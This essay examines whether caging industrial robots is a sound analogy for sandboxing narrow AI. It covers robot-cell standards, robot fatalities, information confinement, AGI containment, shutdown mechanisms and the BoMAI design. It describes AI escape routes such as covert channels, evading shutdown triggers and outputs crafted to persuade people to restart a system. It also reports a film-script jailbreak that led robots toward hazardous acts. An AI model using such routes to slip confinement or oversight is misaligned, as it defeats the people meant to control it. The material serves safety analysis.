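# Is caging industrial robots a useful analogy for confining AI that has no model of humans?

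## What exactly is being compared?

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that does dangerous or repetitive factory work. Traditional ones cannot tell people from objects, so factories fence off the arm and keep people outside the fence while it runs. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, have proposed a similar arrangement. They would train a system on a narrow technical subject, so that it learns as little as possible about people, and run it inside a closed computing environment. One could argue that since fences work for robots that know nothing about people, a software version should work for this sort of AI. The strength of this argument depends on the details of both arrangements, many of which the word "cage" obscures.

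### The welding robot

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's manual for its inspectors, lists the main parts of an industrial robot system: an arm, a controller that powers and directs it, a handheld control called a teach pendant, and a tool at the end of the arm, such as a welding torch. To set up a robot that welds car bodies, a programmer uses the pendant to move the arm through the job at less than 250 millimetres a second, and the controller stores the path as a series of positions. The arm then runs through the positions by itself, much faster, for as long as the production line needs it.

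Nothing in that series of positions represents a worker, so if somebody is standing where the program sends the torch, the torch goes there anyway. In this sense the robot cannot recognise people, even though many robots have touch switches, cameras or ultrasonic detectors to locate their own parts and the objects around them. "Collaborative" robots share a workspace with people, and some slow down or stop when a sensor detects someone close by. The comparison with AI concerns non-collaborative robots, which engineers design to work without direct interaction with workers.

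For those robots, OSHA describes the main protection as "physically separating workers" from the machine while it runs automatically. A fence provides most of this separation, and its gate usually has an interlock, a device that stops the machine when someone opens the gate. The fenced area with its gates and stop devices is a robot cell. The current international standard for robot cells is ISO 10218-2, whose second edition came out in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that, under the standard, a robot application becomes a robot cell when it has safeguards that protect people, so an unguarded arm on an open factory floor doesn't qualify.

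### The sandboxed AI system

The robot's counterpart is a domain-restricted system, an AI that its developers train and use only on a bounded technical subject. Suppose a chemicals company trains a system on physics and chemistry alone and asks it to design a new refrigerant, the fluid that carries heat out of a refrigerator by evaporating and condensing. The training data cover molecular structures, reaction energies, and tables of boiling points and pressures, but leave out medicine, toxicology, history, law, news, fiction and everyday conversation. The company's chemists type in the boiling point and working pressure they want, how much heat a kilogram should carry, and a requirement that the refrigerant not burn. The system returns a file with a molecular structure, the compound's predicted properties and a recipe for making it.

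This system is supposed to lack a human model, meaning knowledge that lets an AI system predict how people think, judge or behave. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) use the term broadly to cover models learned from what people say they want, what they do and what they approve of, as well as attempts to imitate human thinking more generally. One of their examples is a program that accurately predicts whether a person would say yes or no to a description of some outcome. They want more safety research on systems that do without such knowledge. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes one version called STEM AI, a model that works only on science, engineering and mathematics problems.

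Hubinger also uses the word "sandbox" for the range of subjects that the model thinks about. In ordinary computing, a sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, write and connect to, and this is the meaning that matters for a comparison with fences. A system can have either limit without the other. For example, a system with narrow knowledge can still have an open internet connection. The refrigerant system has narrow knowledge and no connection.

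*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) describes how engineers build such limits. Marc Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, programs that run AI models and software tools in a loop to achieve a goal. He recommends a layer of control outside the agent, with fixed and exact rules. Each session of the agent runs in its own isolated environment. Network controls let it send data only to a single gateway, which decides which tools the agent may use and how. If the gateway allows only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price, a shop can work out the most that a customer-service agent could pay out, even without knowing how the agent reasons or whether a customer has tricked it. A fence has the same advantage. Brooker builds such products for his employer and names them in the post, so his account may be somewhat too enthusiastic. He also says that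 he is mostly concerned with what agents *do*, and only a little with what they *say*. The refrigerant system doesn't do anything in his sense, because it only produces a document.

The gateway is an example of an output channel, the permitted route by which a confined system's results reach people or other machines. For the refrigerant system, the output channel is the file that the chemists open. Fences and sandboxes are both enclosures, but a robot cell must by definition protect people, while a sandbox only has to limit the program, whether or not that makes anyone safer.

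### The argument, and who has made it

People mostly draw the comparison in passing, to give a quick picture of what confinement means. What follows is therefore a reconstruction, put as strongly as the idea allows:

1. A traditional industrial robot cannot recognise people, so it cannot adjust its movements to spare them.
2. People can nonetheless work safely near it, because a fence separates them from it.
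3. An AI system without a human model is likewise unable to take people into account.
4. So separating that system from people, by means of a sandbox, should make it safe too.

The analogy is attractive because nobody has to teach the welding robot what a worker is, let alone what a worker would want. Safety comes from the robot's surroundings, which an inspector can walk around and check. If the same holds for AI, developers can build a good enclosure now and put off one of the hardest jobs in the field, getting a machine to understand and respect human wishes.

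Detailed published arguments for this analogy are hard to find. The literature on confining AI, often called "boxing", mostly draws on other sources. The AI Alignment Forum, a site where safety researchers publish, has a topic page called *AI Boxing (Containment)* that lists six references, including *Thinking inside the box* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and *Leakproofing the Singularity* by Roman Yampolskiy. None of the six titles has to do with factories, but titles are weak evidence, since any of these works could contain a paragraph about robot cells.

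The nearest recent statement comes from Fazl Barez, who leads technical work at the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative and doubts that cages will be enough. In *AI robots can go rogue* (June 2026), he wrote that industrial safety standards rested on the premise that if engineers can map the physical path of a robot arm, they can bound its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. He thinks the premise fails for robots that run on foundation models, the large internet-trained models behind chatbots, because such a robot makes up its plan on the spot.

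His article is an opinion piece, and he cites no standard for the premise. OSHA is a bit more cautious about how predictable ordinary robots are. Their movements follow a known pattern as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, but programs are often complicated, and a rare movement can surprise workers. A fence that encloses everywhere the arm can reach still protects people from such a movement. So engineers need to map the arm's reach, which they can do without forecasting each motion.

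Barez is also writing about AI-driven robots in homes and hospitals, not sandboxed software. He and his colleagues used text prompts alone to get robots to do hazardous things. The robots refused a plain order to hit someone, but stopped refusing when the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places to put an explosive device. These robots run on models trained on the internet, which is full of material about people, and they move among people they could hurt. The refrigerant system has neither feature. Barez doesn't discuss the argument above, so his work shouldn't be read as refuting it.

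He does raise a useful question for the analogy, though, which is whether anyone can map in advance what the confined thing is able to do. His own remedy also keeps part of the fence idea. He wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake, so that safety does not depend on the AI being right. Brooker wants the same for software, with the controls placed outside the agent.

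### How to test an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general form of an argument by analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too. Here the source is the robot cell, the target is the sandboxed AI system, and the further feature is that people are safe.

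Arguments from analogy can be excellent or worthless, and the number of resemblances doesn't show which. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants. The resemblances were real, but Reid had shown no connection between having a moon and having inhabitants.

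Some resemblances even count against an analogy's conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is very cold today, like Antarctica, but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Present-day Mars therefore resembles Antarctica more than early Mars did, yet it is less likely to support microbes, because cold hinders life and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it.

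In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed writing an analogy as two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between the two things. Vertical relations connect the features within a single column, for instance as cause and effect. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, so that the shared features are relevant to the feature the argument carries over. She also held that an analogy fails if the target is shown to lack a property essential to how the source works. In her example, physicists made much progress by treating heat as a fluid, but the theory of fluid flow depends on the fluid being conserved, and heat turned out not to be.

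Paul Bartha, in a 2010 book, thought that Hesse and most others still relied too much on overall likeness. He starts with the vertical relations and requires two things. The first, *prior association*, is a clear connection within the source between the shared features and the feature to be carried over. The second, *potential for generalization*, is some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. A difference is critical only if the connection depends on the missing feature. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* describes Bartha's criteria as qualitative, and they produce no score, but a critic and a defender can use them to identify what they should be arguing about.

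This test changes the robot argument. The most striking similarity between the robot and the AI is that neither can take people into account. In the factory, that inability is the reason a fence is needed, and it does nothing to make the robot safe. Its role is the same as that of cold in the case of the Antarctic microbes. A robot that could recognise workers would be no more dangerous behind the same fence, and would probably be a good deal safer outside it.

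A defender of the analogy can reply that ignorance does help with AI, because a system that knows nothing about people will find it harder to fool them. This is one of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for avoiding human models, and it may well be right. But it needs separate evidence. The factory's safety record doesn't support it, because no engineer relies on the welding robot's ignorance to keep the gate shut.

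The argument therefore rests only on separation. Its last step, in the numbered version, depends on the unstated assumption that a sandbox separates a system from people in the way a fence does. For that to be true, the sandbox must do whatever the fence does to keep people from getting hurt. It doesn't matter that one is steel and the other is code, since a deep enough ditch would also protect the workers if the arm couldn't reach across it.

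How strong the analogy must be also depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates analogies that make an idea worth investigating from analogies that make it probable to some degree. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, guessed that pointed metal would attract both, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." If the robot cell is used only to suggest that sandboxes for narrow AI systems deserve study, the analogy doesn't have to be strong. It has to be much stronger if a chemicals company wants to manufacture whatever its system designs on the grounds that the system was in a sandbox at the time. To support that conclusion, somebody has to spell out the prior association on the factory floor, which consists of five facts about a robot cell (the five cage conditions), and then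 look for each of them in the software.

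## Why does a fence protect people from a robot that cannot recognise them?

A robot arm can injure only what it can reach, and a fence keeps people out of its reach. A fence alone is a fairly weak defence, because workers can climb over it and a large robot can bend it. Its protection also depends on the arm, the gate, the job and the product.

### Injury as a transfer of energy

Safety engineers often think of an accident as an unwanted transfer of energy. The psychologist James J. Gibson proposed this view in 1961, arguing that something can injure a living body only by exchanging energy with it, whether mechanical, thermal, electrical, chemical or radiant. In the early 1970s William Haddon, a physician who had led the first US federal agency for highway safety, turned the idea into ten strategies for preventing harm. A factory can build up less energy, release it more slowly, keep people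 away from it in space or time, or put a barrier in between. Haddon's last strategies deal with the damage once the energy has reached someone, for instance through emergency treatment.

Industrial robots need these measures more than most machines do. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin noted in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (1986) that robot arms carry a lot of kinetic energy, move automatically and have no protective casing. The fence takes the place of a casing.

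If the moving parts and load of a robot arm weigh 100 kilograms, they carry about 200 joules of kinetic energy at two metres a second (half the mass times the square of the speed). *Robot safety*, a guide from the fence manufacturer Axelent, lists limits on the energy a collaborative robot may pass into a person's body in a collision, including 1.6 joules for the chest and 0.11 joules for the face. Only part of the arm's 200 joules would go into a person, but even one per cent would exceed both limits. At the teaching speed of 250 millimetres a second, the same arm carries only about three joules. That makes programming much less dangerous, although Sanderson and colleagues pointed out in 1986 that no experiment had yet established a safe slow speed.

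This energy can hurt someone only if it reaches them. Usually the arm hits the person or crushes them against something solid. Robots can also throw broken parts, spray liquids or give off fumes, and a welding torch produces glare. An ordinary wire fence keeps people away from the arm, but glare and fumes pass through the mesh. ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety, describes curtains that factories hang on the fence to stop flying debris and shield workers from the glare. For highly toxic fumes or liquids, Sanderson and colleagues recommended an enclosure of plexiglass or another non-porous material. Engineers therefore need to know what could come out of the cell before they choose a barrier.

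### How far from the arm the gate must be

A cell needs a gate because people have to go in to clean, repair and reprogram the robot. When someone opens the gate, the interlock signals the robot to stop, but a heavy arm takes time to slow down and the person may keep walking. The gate therefore has to be far enough from the robot that the arm stops before the person reaches it.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), better known by its number, ISO 13855, sets out how to work out this distance. The current edition is the third, from November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the general formula:

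S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- S is the separation distance in millimetres, measured from the point where the safeguard reacts to the nearest point where the machine could hurt someone. It can never be less than 100 millimetres.
- K is the speed at which a person approaches. The standard uses 1,600 millimetres a second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand or arm.
- T is the overall response time in seconds, from the moment the safeguard reacts until the danger is over. It includes the delay in the safety controls, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance. Engineers who measure it take the longest of ten measurements.
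- DDS is a single quantity, the distance that part of a body can move past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts.
- Z is an extra allowance for things like measurement error and brakes that lose force with age.

Suppose a robot needs half a second to stop after someone opens its gate. At the reaching speed of 2,000 millimetres a second, K × T is 1,000 millimetres. When the distance is more than 500 millimetres, the standard allows engineers to use the walking speed of 1,600 millimetres a second instead, which reduces K × T to 800 millimetres. The gate must therefore be at least 800 millimetres, plus DDS and Z, from the nearest point of danger. If the brakes wear until the robot needs 0.7 seconds to stop, K × T grows to 1,120 millimetres, and a gate that was far enough away when it was installed may now be too close.

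Besides this general calculation, the 2024 edition has rules for interlocked gates, and treats gates with a lock separately. A lock can hold the gate shut until the arm has stopped.

Many engineers know an older version of the formula, S = (K × T) + C. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, DDS is the new name for C, and the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 gives a more detailed way to calculate it. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the robot-cell standard numbered ISO 10218-2, came out three months after that edition but still refers by date to the 2010 edition, which has the older formula. An engineer who follows the robot standard exactly would put the gate in this example at 800 millimetres plus C.

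A fence can work for a robot that cannot recognise people because neither version of the formula depends on what the robot knows. The formula needs a walking speed, a stopping time and some measurements of the cell, and engineers can obtain all of them without checking whether the robot can tell a worker from a car door.

The formula depends on assumptions about people. ISO 13855 covers people aged 14 or over, and leaves out anyone who runs, jumps or falls towards the machine. Someone running at four metres a second would cover two metres in the half second the robot needs to stop. The standard also leaves out thrown objects, radiation and fumes, since moving a gate a little further away does not reliably protect anyone from them.

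A person can also walk in, let the gate close behind them, and still be inside when someone else restarts the robot. Sanderson and colleagues describe a similar death in Japan, in which one worker started a welding robot while another was still within its reach. Designers following ISO 13855 check whether a whole person could be inside the safeguarded area and, if so, add further protection against an unexpected restart.

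### What holds the arm back

A fence around an industrial robot usually serves to keep people out, although the word "cage" suggests that it holds the robot in. Axelent, which sells such fences, says they are meant to "keep people out, not the robot in". This advice is more believable because the company would presumably like to advertise its fences as robot-proof.

A robot arm can usually reach much further than its job requires, so engineers also limit it to what they call a restricted space, using solid blocks or pins at the joints, switches that trip when the arm goes too far, or safety-rated control software. The restricted space is somewhat larger than the space the robot works in, to give the arm room to slow down and stop. The fence stands further out. People can put their fingers through wire mesh, so Axelent advises leaving at least 120 millimetres between the restricted space and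 the fence. *Limiting devices for industrial robot cells*, from the robot manufacturer ABB, gives 200 millimetres for mesh with openings 40 millimetres square.

Robot standards allow some exceptions. ABB quotes a provision that lets a fence also serve as the limit on the arm's movement, as long as a risk assessment determines how strong the fence must be and how far it may bend. The 2025 standard, as Axelent quotes it, forbids this wherever the robot could deform the fence dangerously. But the standard doesn't require a fence. Machine Design explains that a cell can instead protect people with laser scanners or light curtains, which detect someone coming in, or with safety functions in the robot itself.

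In the usual arrangement, the stops keep the robot's arm from reaching the fence. The fence keeps people away from the arm but never has to withstand the robot, so it can be quite light.

### The five cage conditions

A robot cell's fence protects people only if all of the following conditions hold. The list is inferred from the engineering described above, not quoted from a standard.

1. Harm travels by contact. The arm, or something it throws, has to touch a person. If the robot gave off a poisonous gas, a wire fence of any height would leave the workers outside unprotected.
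2. Engineers can calculate its reach. They know how far the arm extends and how long it takes to stop. If they didn't, they couldn't work out where to put the fence.
3. The machine does not search for weaknesses in the fence. A welding robot moves through the positions in its program, and does so in the same way whether its fence is sound or full of holes. If it pushed at each panel in turn and came back to the loosest one, engineers would have to design the fence for a kind of attack that they now ignore.
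4. The work can go on with nobody inside. Conveyors can bring in car parts and take away the finished body. If the robot needed a helper standing next to it, the fence would enclose the helper as well.
5. What leaves the cell is harmless, or someone else checks it. A welded car body doesn't attack the people who take it away, and inspectors can examine the welds before anyone drives the car. If a robot put the wrong drug into medicine bottles, the fence would protect the factory's workers but not the patients.

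The first two conditions come directly from the energy view of accidents and the separation formula. The third is easy to overlook because nobody expects a welding robot to try to get past its fence. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 does address deliberate interference by adding some cybersecurity requirements, but the concern there is a human intruder who tampers with the controls.

The robot standard, ISO 10218-2, largely leaves out the fifth condition. It applies to workplaces where the public has little or no access and the people around the robot are working adults. It does not cover hazards from processing materials such as food, cosmetics or pharmaceuticals. Other rules and inspectors deal with those, so a cell can fully meet the robot standard and still make a dangerous product.

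A condition does not have to hold all the time, as long as something else protects people when it fails. During repairs, for example, someone usually has to be inside the cell, so the fourth condition fails and the fence no longer helps. The factory then relies on lockout, which means cutting the power and locking the switch in the off position. The injury record shows how much workers' safety depends on lockout.

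### A death inside the rails

On 21 July 1984 a man at a factory in Michigan was operating a die-casting system, which makes parts by forcing molten metal into a mould. A robot took each casting out of the machine, dipped it into a tank to cool and placed it in a trimming press. This took 27 programmed steps and about a minute. Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate separated the robot from the operator.

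The man went into the robot's working area without using the gate, so the interlock never stopped the robot. He may have climbed over the rails, climbed between them, or walked around them. Sanderson and colleagues found a gap of 32 inches (81 centimetres) at one end of the rails and 19 inches (48 centimetres) at the other. Nobody knows why he went in, but he was carrying an air hose, and some of his co-workers thought he wanted to clear scrap metal off the floor.

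The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The robot stalled, but it kept pressing on his chest because it had not completed its programmed movement. The operator of the next machine came to look only after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. The pinned man died five days later. He was 34, had 15 years' experience in die casting, and had just completed a week-long course that warned against entering the area while the robot was running. His co-workers had seen him in there before and had also warned him.

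Investigators from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for workplace safety, thought the rail was "probably less effective in preventing deliberate entry than unintentional entry", according to CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985). The employer replaced the rails with a chain-link fence that closed the gaps.

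The company had installed the steel pole to stop the arm if it moved erratically, but a person could get between the pole and the robot, and neither the victim nor the managers had seen the danger. Sanderson and colleagues advised factories not to use such poles, and suggested software that would reverse the robot when it met an obstruction. Their advice fits the energy view well, because a device that limits the arm's reach can also give the arm something to crush a person against.

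Workers in Japan also entered robots' work areas deliberately. Sanderson and colleagues describe three other Japanese deaths besides the one with the welding robot. In one, a repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. In another, a worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. In the third, a worker stepped between a robot and another machine, then restarted the robot before he was completely out of its way. All the victims, in Japan and Michigan, were experienced, and all had gone in to fix something. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that barriers were no "panacea", because employees will sometimes climb a fence instead of using the gate. They still recommended full fencing with interlocked gates, because it stops unauthorised entry better than rails do.

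CDC also cites two surveys of non-fatal robot injuries, from 1977 and 1984. Unauthorised entry into the robot's working area accounted for 11.2% of the injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden. In both countries the largest share happened while people were programming or repairing the robot. The surveys counted only injuries, so they don't measure how often workers bypassed a guard.

The Michigan worker knew the barrier was there and found a way past it to get something done, which the robot does not do under the third cage condition. Rails that can stop someone from stumbling into the arm may do very little to stop someone who means to go in. Factories can often live with this weakness because only people try to get past the barrier, and training and supervision can partly make up for it. They would need much better barriers if the robots also tried to get past.

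### What the injury counts can show

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the fullest count of later deaths. Larry Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, used the federal Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which combines death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news reports and other records. The census had no separate code for robots, so he searched its short descriptions of each death for words like "robot", "laser guided" and "driverless", then read the matching cases to confirm that a robot was involved.

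He found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them (83%) and mobile robots in the other seven. According to the case descriptions, 32 of the deaths (78%) involved a robot that moved under its own power and made direct contact with the victim. This fits the first cage condition, that harm comes through contact.

Maintenance came up in 24 of the 41 descriptions. Where the text gave details, the worker was most often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne also mentions an earlier investigation of a worker who had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle. For traditional robots, Layne recommends following the rules for the guarded area and, above all, shutting off the power completely and locking it off during non-routine work. Many of these deaths seem to have happened when the fourth condition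 had failed and lockout had not replaced it.

Robot deaths are hard to count. CDC called the Michigan death the first documented one in the United States, while Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm struck a worker at a car plant. NIOSH had also previously counted 61 deaths for 1992–2015, more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne does not discuss the difference, but it most likely comes from his second step, in which he dropped cases where the description used the word "robot" but no robot was involved in the death. A description might, for instance, have mentioned robots only as part of the victim's usual job. NIOSH now uses Layne's lower figure in CDC's *Robotics in the Workplace*.

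Even so, 41 is probably too low. Layne thinks his keywords missed some deaths, and he treats his figures on maintenance and fencing as minimums because a description could leave out either. Only 24.4% of the descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or curtain, but some of the other robots may also have been fenced. Maintenance appears in 42% of cases from the first half of the period and 73% from the second, but this may be because descriptions became more detailed over the years, not because maintenance became more dangerous.

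*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents among the severe non-fatal injuries reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the injuries were mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The study calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. A fence that keeps a whole person out may still let a hand through, and the DDS term in the separation formula accounts for this.

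These studies can't show how well fences work, because that would require knowing how many people worked near robots and for how long. The deaths Layne counted stayed at between seven and nine in each period of roughly five years, while the number of robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This doesn't establish that robots became much safer, because the installations are worldwide, the deaths are American, and nobody counted the hours that American workers spent within reach of a robot. Sanderson and colleagues report one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977, but that ratio doesn't account for how many people worked near those robots or how many of the robots had fences.

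Accidents that fences prevent also go unrecorded, because nobody files a report when a worker walks up to a fence and turns back. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar robots with and without fences, or compare robots with the people who used to do the same jobs by hand. In 1986, Sanderson and colleagues found no data on how much safer robots had made the work they took over.

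The case for fences rests mostly on how they work. Engineers can measure how far a robot's arm reaches and how long it takes to stop, and check that the gate is far enough away. These checks are good evidence that a fence will protect people from a welding robot.

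## Which parts of a robot cell have a counterpart in a sandbox?

The devices in a sandbox that sound like a robot cell's fence, interlock, lockout and conveyor don't necessarily do the same jobs, partly for historical reasons. Fences exist to prevent injuries, while the computer scientists who first studied how to confine a program were trying to protect secrets.

### Confinement as a problem about secrets

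*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer running someone else's program. For example, a firm might run a supplier's tax program on its own accounts. The program has to read the accounts, but the firm doesn't want it to pass them to the supplier. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. A confined program, in his sense, cannot send information to any program except the one that called it.

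Lampson first required that a confined program retain nothing between uses, since it could otherwise store the customer's data and hand them over later. The simplest further rule is total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program. Lampson considered this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs if they are also confined or the customer trusts them, and the customer has to trust the operating system.

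Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are files and other kinds of storage that the confined program can write to and an unconfined program can read.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. The supplier has to see the bill, so the bill could carry a little of the customer's data.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended as a way of communicating, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

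The refrigerant system's results file is a legitimate channel, also called an output channel. Side channels include covert channels and any storage channels the engineers left open by mistake.

Lampson proposed blocking the legitimate and covert channels by having the customer decide what goes into them. For instance, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down to hide its effect on the computer. He warned that this might add a lot of overhead, and suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry as a less demanding option. In 1975 Steven Lipner was more pessimistic. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought engineers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels imposed a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

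A factory inspector can find a gap in a fence by walking around it with a tape measure, as investigators did in Michigan. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel through which information could leak from even a moderately complex computer system. The second cage condition, that engineers can calculate the machine's reach, is therefore harder to meet for information than for a robot arm.

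Lampson's version of confinement also leaves out a danger that matters a great deal for the refrigerant system. He wrote that a program with no unauthorised access can still injure its customer by leaking data or by doing its job badly. Confinement deals only with leaks. He saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, although a dissatisfied customer can use the wrong results as evidence in a claim for compensation. A perfectly confined program could still return a dangerous recipe, so this kind of confinement does nothing to meet the fifth cage condition.

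### Containers for testing AI

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered a program that might itself try to get out. The program is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks about as well as a person. Developers will want to test an AGI before they use it, but if it is dangerous, testing it may be too. They proposed a container in which researchers could safely test an AGI they don't fully understand, and could trust the results.

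Their container has six requirements. It should block unintended channels, much as Lampson wanted, and shut the AI down automatically if something looks wrong. Researchers should be able to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. The other three requirements mostly protect the quality of the evidence. The AI must not be able to alter the logs, a repeated run must give the same result, and experiments that share hardware must not be able to communicate. A factory fence doesn't need to do anything similar, because welding robots don't tamper with inspection records.

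A container of this kind is more like a test chamber than a robot cell on a production line. A factory can keep a robot behind the same fence for its whole working life, but *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes containment as "not a long-term solution". The paper presents it as a way to protect people while developers build systems with more reliable safety properties, such as learning what people value or letting their creators correct them. The proposal to confine a domain-restricted system and then rely on its products for years goes well beyond this temporary use. Perhaps a narrow system could stay in its container longer than a general one, but the guidelines don't make that argument.

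The guidelines identify a weakness that sandboxes share with fences. If a container gets in the way of the work, a researcher may disable something essential to security. The 2016 paper describes a similar risk, that developers may connect a computer they had kept physically disconnected from other networks in order to solve a technical problem. The Michigan worker probably went past the rails for much the same reason.

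### Comparing the parts

The table compares four parts of a robot cell with their usual software counterparts. A likeness is functional if both parts prevent harm in the same way, and verbal if they share only a description.

| Robot cell | Sandbox | What both do | Functional or verbal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Isolation from networks and other programs | Block a direct route to harm | Functional for harm that needs a connection; verbal for harm through the permitted output |
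| Interlock | Automatic halt | Stop the machine when a set event occurs | Functional if the halt comes before the harm |
| Lockout | Taking the system offline | Keep the machine from acting | Functional if the program stops running; verbal if it only loses its network connection |
| Conveyor | Output channel | Let the product out while people stay outside | Functional for moving the product; verbal for safety |

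Isolation is a little more like the stops at a robot's joints than like the fence, because it limits what the program can connect to and does not keep people away from it. The chemists can sit beside the refrigerant computer, and moving them to another building would not make its recipes any safer. Isolation prevents some harms much as joint stops do. For example, a program with no connection to a chemical plant's controls cannot open a valve there directly.

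The interlock has a better counterpart in mechanisms that shut an AI system down automatically when some condition occurs, which Conitzer (2026) discusses in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. An interlock is easy to specify because it trips when someone opens the gate. For a sandbox, engineers have to decide which behaviour should cause a halt, and Conitzer points out that they may not know what to look for, especially if the AI is trying to avoid detection. He suggests making shutdown the AI's own main goal, so that a system with unexpectedly dangerous abilities would use them to get itself switched off. He doesn't claim that this would certainly work, and one of his worries is that training may not give the AI exactly the goal its designers intended.

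Timing is also harder to handle in software. Engineers can use the separation formula to calculate how far from a robot to put a gate, but they have no similar way to calculate how long a chemist will take to act on a message. A halt that comes even one second after a harmful instruction has left the sandbox does not bring the instruction back.

Lockout works because a robot without power can't strike anyone. "Taking a system offline" can mean cutting its network connection or stopping the program, and only the second is much like lockout. Even after the program stops, its earlier output remains. Conitzer considers having people look at an AI's work only after shutting the AI down, and points out that the work might be designed to trick them into restarting the AI outside the sandbox. Factories don't have this problem because the parts a robot makes can't persuade anyone to restore its power.

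The conveyor has the weakest counterpart of the four. Safety engineers worry that a person might get in through the conveyor's opening, as one of the Japanese workers did when he climbed over a conveyor, whereas the concern with an output channel is what comes out. Developers can reduce that risk by narrowing the channel, for instance by letting the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues thought this would be effective but would make the AI much less useful. An AI choosing among four options, for example, couldn't describe a refrigerant unless somebody had already written the options.

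### A door that ends the episode

The closest formal counterpart of an interlock is probably the design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn it a high numerical reward. A very capable program might learn to earn the most by taking control of whatever provides the reward, and then neutralising anyone who could interfere. The design is meant to remove that incentive.

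The program is called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI puts some text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. The steps are grouped into episodes. "Myopic" means that BoMAI considers only the rewards it can still earn in the current episode:

V = E[r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m−1)]

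Here m is the number of steps in an episode, j is the current step, counting from 0, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns zero. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each worth at most 1 point, and the operator presses the button after four. BoMAI can then earn at most 4 points instead of 10.

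While the door is closed, BoMAI can't affect anything outside. By the time the door opens, it has received all its reward for that episode. A plan to gain power outside would therefore earn it no reward, even if BoMAI knew how to carry it out.

The order of events is the same as at a robot cell whose gate stays locked until the arm has stopped. But the interlock on a robot cell stops the machine from moving, whereas BoMAI's door removes the AI's motive to look for a way out. The third cage condition is that the machine does not search for weaknesses in the fence. A welding robot meets it without any effort from its designers because it has no such motive, but Cohen and colleagues have to design for it.

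But BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it could learn something false. It considers many possible models of the world and plans with whichever one seems most probable. In one model, the reward is the number that the operator enters. In another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone might change after the episode ends. If nobody has ever changed the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has seen. But if BoMAI used the second model, its plans would take into account what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if, roughly, its rewards for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused.

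BoMAI's design penalises memory use to favour benign models. Before BoMAI has seen any evidence, a model that needs ℓ cells of memory during an episode gets a weight proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. Other things being equal, ten extra cells reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of about 1,000 if β is 0.5, and by a factor of ten billion if β is 0.1. The hope is that a model that follows the outside world during the episode will need more memory than one that follows only the room.

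Their safety theorem is:

lim(β→0) P[there is an episode i₀ such that, for every i > i₀, ν̂(i) is benign] = 1

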